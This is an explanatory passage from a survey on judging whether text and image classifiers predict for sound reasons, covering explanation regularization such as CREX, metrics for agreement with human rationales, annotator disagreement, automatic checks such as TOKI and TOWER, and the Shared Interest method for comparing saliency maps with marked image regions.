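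Du and colleagues edited the beer test reviews by removing every sentence that contained "taste", "smell", "aroma", "flavor" or "drinking". They call the result an adversarial dataset, although it doesn't contain adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody searched for changes that would fool the networks. A network that judged a beer's appearance by its taste should perform worse on the edited reviews. The gains from CREX were small, and they were smallest for the self-attention network, whose credibility had improved most on the beer reviews.

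### Why test accuracy stays the same

One beer review shows how credibility can change without affecting accuracy. The ordinary self-attention network gave almost as much weight to a sentence about taste as to one about appearance, while the CREX network put most of its weight on the one about appearance. Both labelled the review correctly, with 99.9% and 99.7% confidence respectively.

People who enjoy a beer's taste probably tend to praise its appearance too, so in this collection taste words help predict the appearance rating. The researchers split the collection at random, so taste words are just as useful in the test reviews. A network that relies on them loses no accuracy there, just as the Fisher vector classifier lost none by relying on copyright tags. CREX stops the network from using taste words, and better use of the words about appearance can do little more than make up for that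 loss. CREX improves accuracy only on reviews where taste words are missing or misleading.

Part of the benefit comes from the sparsity term rather than from human knowledge. When Du and colleagues trained the convolutional network on film reviews with that term but no rationales, its divergence fell from 2.86 to 2.58 and its accuracy on Kaggle rose by 1.4 points. These changes are nearly half of the full method's improvement in credibility and about a third of its gain on Kaggle. With 500 rationales, the network was already about as accurate as with 1,500.

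A much simpler method did nearly as well as CREX on these collections. The researchers added the marked passages to the training data as extra texts, without any new loss. On Kaggle, this gave the self-attention network slightly higher accuracy than CREX (75.8% against 75.2%) but also higher divergence (2.25 against 1.91). More credible networks tended to do better on new data, but the relationship was loose.

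### Whether agreement explains the gains

*Explanation regularization* means training a model so that its attributions match human rationales. *ER-Test* (2022) proposes testing models trained this way on new datasets, on contrast sets (texts with small edits that change the right label) and on functional tests of particular skills. A better score on any of these doesn't prove that the model relies more on the words people marked.

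In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a pretrained language model on film-review sentences and guided one attribution, the attention weights in the model's last layer, towards human rationales. They measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, roughly the chance that a word people marked ranks above an unmarked one. AUC rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for the guided attribution but barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, for DecompX, an attribution that follows information through all the layers. Training had apparently changed the last layer to satisfy the loss and left the rest of the model's reasoning unchanged. The model's average F1 on four outside collections still rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points, so something other than reliance on the marked words must have caused the gain.

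The researchers then forced high agreement for attributions that cover the whole model. This made the model rely more on the marked words, and one version's DecompX score rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But its F1 fell by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four outside collections. With another attribution, F1 fell by 15 points on one collection. Across 15 runs per setting, agreement with rationales did not predict performance on new data.

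This result weakens Du and colleagues' explanation of their gains but doesn't refute it. CREX compares the network's outputs before and after a deletion, so just rearranging the last layer isn't enough to satisfy it. But Du and colleagues used the same kind of attribution to train the networks and to score them, and they didn't check the improvement with a second kind. Ferreira and colleagues studied only sentiment, with a single pretrained model that was already far more accurate on new data than Du and colleagues' networks.

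In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) point out that the label loss and the explanation loss can also pull the weights in opposite directions during training, so that the model hardly improves on either. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a trade-off in a hate-speech classifier. The classifier's agreement with rationales rose by about 1.1% and its accuracy on a different collection of tweets by 0.47%, while its accuracy on the original data fell by 0.8%. These changes are in the direction Du and colleagues would expect, but they are tiny.

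### Scoring agreement word by word

The result for the example sentence depends heavily on the choice of score. Token-level F1, which Rathee and colleagues use for yes-or-no explanations, requires a list of selected words, so someone must decide how many to select. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) selects as many as people mark on average, about 30% of the words in a film-review sentence. For the nine-word example, that is 2.7 words, which rounds to three.

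The three words with the highest scores are "funny", "film" and "warm". The person marked "warm", "very" and "funny", so two words match, and precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67. If the sign of the score is ignored, the fourth word is "slow", which lowers precision to 2/4 and F1 to 0.57. If only words that support the label count, the fourth word is "very", which raises F1 to 0.86. Du and colleagues ignore the sign, so they treat a word that counts against the label in the network's prediction the same as one that supports it.

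A related score, IOU-F1, starts from the intersection over union (IOU), the number of words both sides chose divided by the number that at least one side chose. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales in text, borrowed this measure from computer vision to give credit for partial matches. In the version that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues use, a text counts as a match if the ratio is at least 0.5. With three selected words, the ratio is 2/4 and the text scores 1. Adding "slow" as a fourth lowers the ratio to 2/5 and the score to 0. Without the threshold, the measure would add no information to F1, because F1 always equals 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU).

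The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require such a cut-off, and is commonly estimated by average precision. The marked words rank first, third and fifth by absolute score, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.76.

The divergence is infinite for this sentence. After rescaling, "film" has 0.25 of the network's total score and "slow" has 0.125, but both words have zero in the human rationale, so the divergence includes 0.25 × log(0.25/0). Anyone who calculates it must replace the zeros with a small number, and Du and colleagues don't state what they used. Making that number 100 times smaller would add about 0.86 to the divergence for this sentence, more than any improvement in the table of results. Divergences from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers treated zeros in the same way.

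### When people mark different words

All these scores assume that the human rationale is right. Du and colleagues found that their convolutional network was quite robust to missing marks but very sensitive to wrong ones. Its accuracy on new data fell considerably when about 10% of the marks were wrong. When two people mark different words, it may be impossible to tell who made the mistake.

Agreement depends heavily on the task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for sentiment, 0.64 for judgments of grammar and 0.46 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sentiment and grammar figures probably overstate agreement, because two people were checking rationales that a language model had proposed.

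Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether these differences are related to people's backgrounds. They analysed rationales from 744 people in six groups of equal size, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Participants labelled texts from two sentiment datasets and one dataset of common-sense questions, then marked the words that supported their choice. To compare reasons fairly, the researchers kept only the texts that all six groups had labelled the same way.

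The groups still marked different words. On the sentiment tasks, young Black annotators agreed least with the others. Token F1 between the annotators' rationales and those of 16 language models averaged only 0.29, and a typical model scored about 0.05 higher with its best-matched group than with its worst-matched group. The models generally agreed more with older and White annotators, though the differences were small for the common-sense questions. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but in most comparisons they agreed less with the human rationales.

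The gap between groups is modest, and each text had only one annotator from each group, so a difference on a single text may reflect the individual annotators rather than their groups. Still, a credibility score depends partly on who marked the texts. Two models with equal accuracy could swap credibility rankings if the researchers recruited different annotators.

### Hard and soft scores for hate speech

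*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how to combine conflicting rationales. It uses two datasets: HateXplain, with about 20,000 English social media posts and three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain, with about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians and two experts per comment. It reports lower agreement on rationales in English (alpha = 0.49) than in Portuguese (alpha = 0.62).

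They trained models on different summaries of the same marks. A *hard* rationale keeps only the words that a majority marked. A *soft* rationale weights each word by how many people marked it. Between the two are options such as the union, which keeps every word that anyone marked. They used these summaries with two existing training methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first teaches a model to fill in hidden parts of the rationale and then to classify. Supervised rational attention (SRA) matches the model's attention to the rationale while the model learns the labels.

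The scores come in two kinds as well. Token F1 and IOU-F1 are hard scores, which compare lists of selected words. AUPRC is a soft score, which uses the model's graded weights. On HateXplain, the results included the following:

| Method and training rationale | Token F1 | IOU-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, hard | 0.504 | 0.141 | 0.745 |
| MRP, union | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.239 |
| SRA, hard | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 |
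| SRA, soft, with a KL loss | 0.681 | 0.530 | 0.798 |
| SRA, soft, with a soft cross-entropy loss | 0.474 | 0.372 | 0.725 |

For MRP, the ranking depends on which score is used. The model trained on the union is slightly more credible than the one trained on hard rationales by token F1 and far more credible by IOU-F1, but much less credible by AUPRC. Across the models tested on HateXplain, AUPRC had a correlation of 0.50 with token F1 and 0.01 with IOU-F1.

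Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft scores generally favour softer rationales, but the evidence is mixed. On the Portuguese data, SRA trained on hard rationales had the best result on all three scores. The highest IOU-F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, came from a model trained on randomly sampled words, a result that is hard to interpret as a success. Muscato and colleagues also used a fixed random seed, so some differences may be accidents of a single training run. Their results show more convincingly that the choice of score matters. All the scores used attention weights as the explanation, which may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

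### Whether one correct rationale exists

A text often has several good rationales. For *DuTrust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) collected Chinese sentiment texts, such as a complaint that a salon had a bad attitude and gave a bad perm. Either half is enough to justify the label "negative". Annotators therefore listed every set of words that could support the label by itself, on average 1.4 sets per text, and the researchers scored each model against the set it matched best.

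Even with this generous rule, agreement was low. Three pretrained models were 95% to 96% accurate on a standard test set, but their F1 for agreement on the new texts was only about 38% to 40%. The new texts were deliberately difficult, however, and the models labelled only 65% to 68% of them correctly, which makes the contrast less stark.

Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough evidence to support a judgment. *ERASER* notes that human rationales are generally sufficient but don't necessarily include all the evidence. A classifier that uses an equally good word that nobody marked will lose precision, even though its reason is sound.

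Disagreement can also carry information about the label. In one English post from *Disagreeing Rationales*, an attack on supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and the third chose "offensive". Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A majority vote removes these words, even though they might explain the different label. The SRA model trained on hard rationales selected the majority's six words and predicted "hate speech". A version trained on soft rationales selected all nine marked words and gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7.

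The main argument for keeping the whole distribution of human answers is that majority voting permanently discards information about how people disagreed. With three annotators, it treats a word as certainly relevant if two of them marked it and as irrelevant if only one did, although the difference is a single person. It can also hide a minority's reasons entirely, which matters if the people who best recognise an insult are a minority of the annotators. Researchers who keep the individual answers can still calculate a majority later.

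However, averaging the marks for each word loses information about which words each person chose together. Suppose one person justifies the label of the example sentence with "warm" and another with "very funny". Averaging gives "warm", "very" and "funny" half a mark each. A model that selects "very funny" and a model that selects "warm" and "very" then look equally good, although only the first exactly matches a person's rationale. Scoring against each person's rationale separately, as *DuTrust* does with its alternative sets, preserves the difference.

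The argument against keeping every answer is that some are mistakes. With two or three annotators per text, a word that only one of them marked could reflect a real difference of opinion or an accidental click. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but asking more people doesn't necessarily produce a consensus. They had five people rate a model's explanations for forty posts from 1 to 5. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings of how sensible the highlighted words looked were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. More annotators would at least show how common each view is, but their cost is one reason to look for checks that don't need annotators.

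## Automatic checks that a prediction's reasons fit its class

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) replaces annotators' judgment with a computed measure of how related words are in meaning. Its method, TOKI, checks only a text classifier's correct predictions, to identify those made for bad reasons. It counts a prediction as trustworthy if the words that contributed most to it are semantically related to the predicted class. Related words needn't have similar meanings; "penguin" and "Antarctica" are related, and so are "hot" and "cold".

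### How TOKI reaches a verdict

TOKI starts from an attribution, which several methods can supply, but it did best with LIME. LIME removes random words from thousands of copies of a text, records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the words' scores.

TOKI measures relatedness using *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program learns from large collections of text so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). For example, the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Embeddings reflect the biases of the texts they are learned from, so TOKI combines six embedding models.

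TOKI explains the classifier's predictions on a large sample of training texts and uses the words that contributed to them to find keywords for each class. These keywords capture indirect connections that would be missed by comparing each word only with the name of the class. For example, "extension" seems to have little to do with "computer", but it is closely related to "file", which is related to "computer". A distance threshold, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues set at 0.3, controls how easily a word becomes a keyword. Above 0.6, TOKI treated every word as a keyword and accepted too many predictions.

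TOKI accepts a prediction if it rests mainly on keywords. In the sentence "The film is slow but warm and very funny" from the discussion of CREX, four words support the label "positive", with the same invented scores as before: "funny" (0.30), "film" (0.20), "warm" (0.15) and "very" (0.05). If only "funny" and "warm" are keywords for "positive", they have 0.45 of the total of 0.70, or 64%. The prediction passes if "mainly" means more than half, even though "film", a likely shortcut, has more than a quarter of the total.

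Nguyen Tung and colleagues describe a prediction that fails such a check. A classifier built on the language model BERT correctly labelled an Amazon review "negative", with high confidence, but the words that contributed most were "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which is related to "negative". When the researchers deleted some of the irrelevant words, the classifier changed its answer to "positive", although the review still contained phrases such as "slow" and "rough patch". This confirms, without depending on LIME, that the classifier relied on the wrong words.

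They then took a positive review that the same classifier had labelled correctly and for sensible reasons. Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" changed the label to "negative". A sensible explanation for one prediction therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is free of shortcuts, because a shortcut word may be absent from that text. The researchers, who apply TOKI to single predictions, similarly warn that a model isn't necessarily trustworthy even if most of its observed predictions are.

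Tests of adversarial robustness had not revealed the problem in the negative review. Neither an automatic attack nor replacing ten influential words with synonyms by hand changed the classifier's answer.

### Agreement with human judgments

The researchers compared TOKI's verdicts with human judgments of 5,854 predictions. They derived much of this data from existing studies, including HateXplain, whose annotators had marked rationales. The baseline ignored reasons and accepted a prediction if the classifier's confidence reached 0.9. The table gives each method's accuracy and the share of untrustworthy predictions it caught. TOKI used LIME for these results. The shares of trustworthy predictions are calculated from the reported rates.

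| Texts | Predictions | Trustworthy, according to people | Accuracy: TOKI | Accuracy: confidence | Untrustworthy caught: TOKI | Untrustworthy caught: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 87% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 34.0% |
| Posts about mental health | 1,945 | 62% | 87.8% | 61.5% | 77.5% | 73.2% |
| HateXplain | 3,306 | 91% | 93.3% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 60.5% |
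| Six other collections | 245 | 92% | 92.2% | 86.1% | 73.7% | 10.5% |

TOKI was more accurate than the baseline on every set. On the mental-health posts and HateXplain, the two methods caught similar shares of the untrustworthy predictions, but the baseline also rejected many trustworthy ones. On HateXplain, the baseline rejected about 36% of the predictions that people considered trustworthy, compared with 4% for TOKI.

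A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether its reasons are good. Depending on the set, 6% to 29% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were untrustworthy, while 51% to 91% of less confident predictions were trustworthy.

But a rule that accepted every prediction would also beat the baseline on all four sets. People judged most of the predictions trustworthy, so this rule would be 62% to 92% accurate. TOKI is more accurate than the rule by 26 percentage points on the mental-health posts, 6 on the first set and about 2 on HateXplain. It has no advantage on the last set, where the reported rates correspond to 226 trustworthy predictions and 19 untrustworthy ones. TOKI classified 226 of those 245 correctly, as many as the rule would.

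TOKI is more useful in this case than its accuracy suggests. It rejected 28 predictions in the last set, and people agreed with 14 of the rejections. An auditor who read only those 28 explanations would find 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions, whereas a random sample of 28 would contain about two. The researchers also report the geometric mean of the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy predictions that a method identifies correctly. A rule that accepts everything scores zero on this measure. On the last set, TOKI scores 0.831 and the baseline 0.312.

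The abstract's claim that TOKI is 142% more accurate than the baseline can't refer to the accuracies in the table. The baseline's lowest accuracy is 61.5%, so even a perfect method would be only 63% more accurate. The researchers chose TOKI's threshold using its results on these same sets, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones. A later version of *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, published in 2025, adds a collection of software issues and raises the total to about 8,000 predictions. The new predictions add little evidence about bad reasons, because people judged about 98% of them trustworthy.

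TOKI's accuracy also varied with the attribution method. On the mental-health posts, it was 87.8% with LIME, 73.5% when it scored words by deleting them and 53.9% with a method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's embedding. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the labels that TOKI had to match apparently changed with the method too. The reported rates imply that about 62% of the predictions counted as trustworthy with LIME, 53% with deletion and 82% with gradients. On the researchers' laptop, checking the HateXplain predictions with LIME took more than five days, or about 140 seconds per prediction, compared with about 1.5 seconds with deletion.

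Nguyen Tung and colleagues also used the weaknesses that TOKI identified to guide an adversarial attack. Across ten datasets, it fooled the classifiers at least as often as an established attack and changed fewer words on average. On Amazon reviews, it succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 19% for the established attack. This suggests that reliance on unrelated words makes classifiers easier to fool. However, the experiment didn't test whether the predictions that TOKI rejects are easier to change than those it accepts.

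### Relatedness to the class name alone

TOKI's keywords are essential. Without them, it compared words only with the class name, and its accuracy with LIME fell to between 10% and 42%. On HateXplain, this version accepted only 1.4% of the predictions that people considered trustworthy. People evidently accept many reasons that are not closely related to the class name.

In *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) developed TOWER, which compares the words in a LIME explanation with the class name and can return "undefined" in borderline cases. They set the boundary between related and unrelated words using 32,000 synonym pairs and 32,000 random pairs.

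TOWER was good at detecting artificial shortcuts. Cho and colleagues picked a random Wikipedia sentence for each class and added it to some or all of that class's training texts. The more texts contained the sentence, the lower TOWER rated the classifier, for every combination of dataset and model they tried. This success is partly due to tuning, because they had chosen TOWER's settings to produce the steepest decline on such classifiers. A random sentence is also the easiest kind of shortcut for a relatedness check to detect, since most of its words have nothing to do with the class.

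Three of the researchers then judged explanations from ordinary pretrained classifiers. To make sure they considered the text, each had to guess its class before seeing the explanation, and they discarded texts that a judge had misclassified. They considered 293 of the remaining 328 predictions trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undecidable. TOWER accepted only 40% of the trustworthy ones. When it labeled a prediction untrustworthy, the judges agreed 14% of the time, compared with 6% for predictions picked at random.

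Cho and colleagues suspect that class names such as "positive" and "negative" are too general for many words to be close to them. They point out that 32 of TOWER's 63 clear errors (51%) came from three review collections with these two classes. But those collections also supplied 151 of the 328 predictions (46%), so they produced hardly more than their share of the errors. TOKI's improvement after adding keywords is better evidence that a class name alone is too narrow a reference.

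### Machine-checkable concepts

Images have no words to compare with the class name, so Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, check whether a network detects the concepts that go with its answer. Their program defines the concepts automatically. In their main experiments, each pair of classes has one concept, which stands for whatever those two classes share and the others lack.

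With the three classes cat, dog and zebra, the concepts are cat/dog, cat/zebra and dog/zebra. A picture of a cat should have the first two and lack the third, so the expected list is (1, 1, 0). The researchers add a layer to an already trained network and train that layer to detect the concepts. If the network answers "cat" but the layer's output is (1, 0, 0), only two of the three entries match. In general, the check accepts a predicted class ŷ if

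(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[ĉᵢ = cᵢ^ŷ] ≥ t

where M is the number of concepts, ĉᵢ is 1 if the layer detects concept i and 0 if not, cᵢ^ŷ is the value expected for the class ŷ, and 𝟙 is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. The threshold t was 1 for the two datasets with ten classes, so all 45 concepts had to match. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.98.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy when accepted | Accuracy when rejected | Share rejected |
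|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 89% | 93% | 48% | 9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92% | 99% | 77% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 (varied objects) | 59% | 65% | 30% | 16% |

Accepted predictions were more accurate on all three datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST the check rejected almost a third of the predictions, and 77% of the rejected ones were correct. On CIFAR-100, about a third of the accepted predictions were still wrong.

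Nanda and colleagues got very similar accuracy when they accepted the same share of images using calibrated confidence, which is confidence adjusted to match how often the network is right. The advantage of using concepts is adversarial robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, the check rejected at least 99% of the images altered by four standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, it rejected at least 98% for three of the attacks but only 41% for the fourth, and on CIFAR-100 it rejected about half.

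Those attacks aimed only to change the label. The researchers also tried an attack that changed the concepts to match the new label. On CIFAR-10, this required an average ℓ₂ change of 5.31, compared with 0.31 for changing the label alone and 0.35 for an attack that also had to get past the confidence check. People noticed the larger changes 85% of the time but did no better than guessing with the label-only changes. The standard deviation of the larger changes was 5.62, which is more than their average, so some images probably needed changes much smaller than 5.31.

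A survey showed 150 online workers CIFAR-10 images for one second each. They correctly classified about 91% of the images the check accepted and 83% of those it rejected, and they disagreed more about the rejected ones. The check therefore seems to pick out images that are hard for people too, which is useful but doesn't show that the network had bad reasons for its answers.

The concepts contain no human knowledge beyond the class labels. Every picture labelled "horse" has the same list of expected concepts. If a copyright tag appears mostly on horse pictures, the added layer can learn to use the tag as a sign of the horse concepts. A tagged picture of a sports car might then get the label "horse" along with a full set of matching concepts, and the prediction would pass the check. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to recognise the concepts, and they present this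 as a trade-off for full automation. Their method tests whether two outputs of a network are consistent with each other, while TOKI at least compares the classifier with something outside it, the way people use words.

### Related words and good reasons

A check based on relatedness can accept a bad reason. In "not good", the word "good" is related to "positive" but should not lead to that label, and Cho and colleagues list such phrases among TOWER's weaknesses. Opposites can also pass the check. Nguyen Tung and colleagues count "hot" and "cold" as related, and by the same definition "terrible" is related to "positive", so a check of relatedness alone would not detect that the word supports the opposite class.

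Words that are only associated with a topic are harder to deal with. "Antarctica" is related to "penguin", but a classifier that recognises articles about penguins by the word "Antarctica" will make mistakes with articles about seals. Indirect associations add to the problem, since the kind of chain that connects "extension" to "computer" could also connect a famous director's name to "masterpiece" and then to "positive".

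*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a film-review classifier in which "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" were strong signs of a positive review, but so were "animated" and "spielberg". The name "seagal", after an actor known for martial-arts films, had more influence than "failure". The paper counts a word as a genuine reason if people would expect it to be a determining factor in the label, all else being equal. This standard is better than relatedness because it depends on what the word contributes to the judgment. Replacing "masterpiece" with "failure" should change the verdict on a film, but replacing one director's name with another should not. To apply the standard, someone still has to decide what people would expect.

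Good reasons can also consist of words unrelated to the class. Any reader would recognise "I want my money back" as a complaint, although none of its words is closely related to "negative". "Back" was one of the words that exposed the bad prediction in the Amazon example, so the same word can be a shortcut in one review and a good reason in another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that negation is often necessary, but not sufficient, for working out the right label. A classifier that ignored "not" because it is unrelated to the class would misread "not good".

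These examples raise the question of whether words should be judged one at a time. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label, because a capable reader works out the meaning from how the words combine. With two classes, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. On this view, even relying on TOKI's keywords would be a kind of shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) replies that some words are much better evidence than others. A reviewer could easily dislike pizza, for example, but is unlikely to think "amazing" is a negative word. That seems right for words that express a verdict, which are also the words where relatedness works best. But even "amazing" can mislead, as in "It's amazing how dull this film is."

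A relatedness score is also the same for every reader, while people's judgments depend on what they know. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that an explanation full of medical terms may convince a layperson even when a doctor would see that its reasoning is flawed. An embedding model would probably score that explanation highly, since the terms are related to the diagnosis whether or not they support it. Language models can take context into account, but *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair and statistically unreliable. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025), their ratings of explanations differed significantly from people's.

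## Image classifiers compared with the regions people mark

People can mark pictures as well as texts, for example by outlining a mole or drawing a box around a dog. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares these regions with a classifier's saliency maps, so users can sort thousands of predictions by how well the two match. Without this sorting, people usually inspect a few saliency maps one by one, and the ones they pick may not be typical.

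### The three coverage scores

Let G be the set of pixels that a person marked and S the set that the saliency map highlights. The method calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Intersection over union:* IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the ratio used earlier for words, now applied to pixels.
- *Ground truth coverage:* GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the marked region that the map highlights.
- *Saliency coverage:* SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the highlighted pixels that lie in the marked region.

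GTC is the same as recall, and SC is the same as precision.

Suppose a person marks 100 pixels, the map highlights 80, and 60 pixels are in both sets. The two sets together contain 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. GTC is 60/100 = 0.6 and SC is 60/80 = 0.75. Very different maps can have the same IoU:

| Map | Highlighted pixels | Overlap | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
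| The example above | 80 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Half of the marked region and nothing else | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The whole region and as much background again | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

GTC and SC distinguish these maps, but neither is enough by itself. A map highlighting the entire picture would have a GTC of 1, and one highlighting a single pixel of the object would have an SC of 1. IoU is a convenient single number for ranking pictures, but it adds no information to GTC and SC, because 1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1.

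None of the scores depends on which part of the object the map highlights. The 60 shared pixels could cover a dog's face or a patch of fur on its back, although most people would consider the face a much better reason for answering "dog".

As with words, someone must decide how many pixels count as highlighted, and Boggust and colleagues used several rules. For LIME, which removes small patches of a picture instead of words, they kept the five patches that most increased the model's support for its answer. For a gradient-based method, they kept the pixels whose scores were more than one standard deviation above the average. A stricter rule usually raises SC and lowers GTC and IoU. Maps with smooth, continuous regions also tend to score higher than maps with scattered dots. An IoU of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning, and Boggust and colleagues advise against comparing scores across saliency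 methods or cut-off rules.

The marked region is also imprecise, even when annotators agree about it. For ordinary photographs, the researchers used the boxes that come with ImageNet, a large public image collection. A ball that touches all four sides of a square box fills only π/4 of it, so a map that highlighted exactly the ball would have an IoU of about 0.79. A box also shows where an object is rather than what people use to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues point out that a dog's face may be enough to identify it, but a person may need to see the ice rink to know that a round black object is a hockey puck.

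### Eight categories of behaviour

The researchers sorted and inspected many predictions and identified eight categories based on the scores and whether the answer was correct. The examples below use ResNet50, a standard network, with LIME as the saliency method.

| Scores | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned:* the map covers almost all of a trailer truck | *Confuser:* the network calls a moped a "motor scooter" |
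| High SC, low GTC | *Sufficient subset:* the map highlights only a tractor's tyre | *Insufficient subset:* the network answers "whippet" for a shopping cart with two whippets in it |
| Low IoU | *Sufficient context:* the map highlights a helmet for "snowmobile" | *Distractor:* the network answers "church" for a moped with a church behind it |
| High GTC, low SC | *Context dependent:* the map highlights a streetcar and its tracks | *Context confusion:* the network answers "harvester" for a trailer truck beside a field |

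Three of the four wrong answers are partly due to the benchmark's labels. "Moped" and "motor scooter" are hard to tell apart, and the pictures of the whippets and the church each contain two objects but have only one official label. A category can therefore point to bad labels as well as bad reasoning.

The definitions also overlap. IoU can't exceed GTC or SC, so a picture with high SC and a GTC of 0.2 has an IoU of at most 0.2 and fits the "low IoU" row too. Boggust and colleagues recommend setting the cutoffs for high and low from the distribution of scores. The number of pictures in each category depends partly on these cutoffs. The worked example, with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, could fall into several categories or none, depending on where they are set.

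### What users learned

The researchers tried the method with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes examining a network that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. They had trained the network on ISIC 2016, a public collection of lesion photographs that includes an outline of each lesion. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 82.2%.

The dermatologist at first became more confident after seeing malignant lesions that the network had classified correctly and whose maps matched the outlines. But many other maps highlighted skin far from the lesion or artefacts in the photograph. These artefacts appeared only in benign pictures, so the network could have used them as a shortcut for classifying lesions as benign. In a clinic, the same artefacts might appear next to a melanoma. The dermatologist was willing to overlook a few such maps but found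 too many, and concluded, "I would discard the model."

When a map covered the lesion and some of the surrounding skin, the dermatologist wondered whether the network had detected changes that doctors miss, because cancerous cells can extend beyond a lesion's visible edge. The dermatologist was somewhat concerned when a map covered only part of a lesion, because the rest sometimes had important signs of cancer.

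Both reactions may result partly from the rule of keeping five patches. If a small lesion fills two patches and the map highlights five, at least three of them must be surrounding skin. If a large lesion fills ten, the map can cover only half of them, even if the network uses them all. The rule could therefore produce both patterns without any difference in how the network reasons.

The study is encouraging but small. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the dermatologist might have missed the network's reliance on backgrounds if shown random pictures, but they had no comparison group to test this. They also don't report erasing the artefacts to see whether the network's answers changed.

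The other user was a machine-learning researcher who had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a saliency method that looks for a small set of words that is enough for a model to keep its prediction. In 45 minutes, the researcher compared SIS explanations with the passages people had marked as rationales in beer reviews that a network had rated for appearance. Most explanations had high SC, meaning that almost all the selected words were in the marked passages.

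Some of the reasons with these high scores were bad. In one common pattern, the network predicted the rating correctly from the word "beautiful" alone. The word was in the marked passage, but the researcher thought that such general praise shouldn't be enough to distinguish a beer's appearance from its other qualities. Some of the low scores came from incomplete or incorrect human annotations, which the researcher had never noticed while skimming an unsorted file of reviews for the original SIS study.

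Boggust and colleagues also showed how to test a network without existing annotations. A user marks any region of a picture, and the tool compares it with a saliency map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tried this on a picture of an otterhound with a person. Marking the dog returned three dog breeds, though not "otterhound", and marking only its snout still returned dogs. Marking the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Marking a hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", perhaps because hands often appear in pictures of these objects.

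This is a quick way to find possible shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a hand would make the network answer "cleaver". Testing that would require adding or removing the hand.

### The same score for the model and the map

All of these scores compare a person's marks with a heatmap, not with the model itself. *Unifying VXAI* points out that a person who sees an unexpected heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

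Researchers can't use a single score to judge both the model and the saliency method, because judging the model requires assuming that the map is faithful, and judging the method requires assuming that the model has good reasons. The SIS researcher judged both in the same session, treating high SC as a sign that SIS worked well and then using SIS explanations to find faults in the network. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the second depends on the first, and the first assumes that the network had mostly learned the right features.

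*Unifying VXAI* states that such comparisons assume a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended reasons. The review found 119 publications that compare explanations with a known or annotated answer, more than for any of the other 40 groups of metrics it identified. Of these, 69 used human annotations and 50 used synthetic data. The review classifies such a comparison as a test of faithfulness only if the data allow a single reason for each label, which is possible with synthetic data. It classifies comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility.

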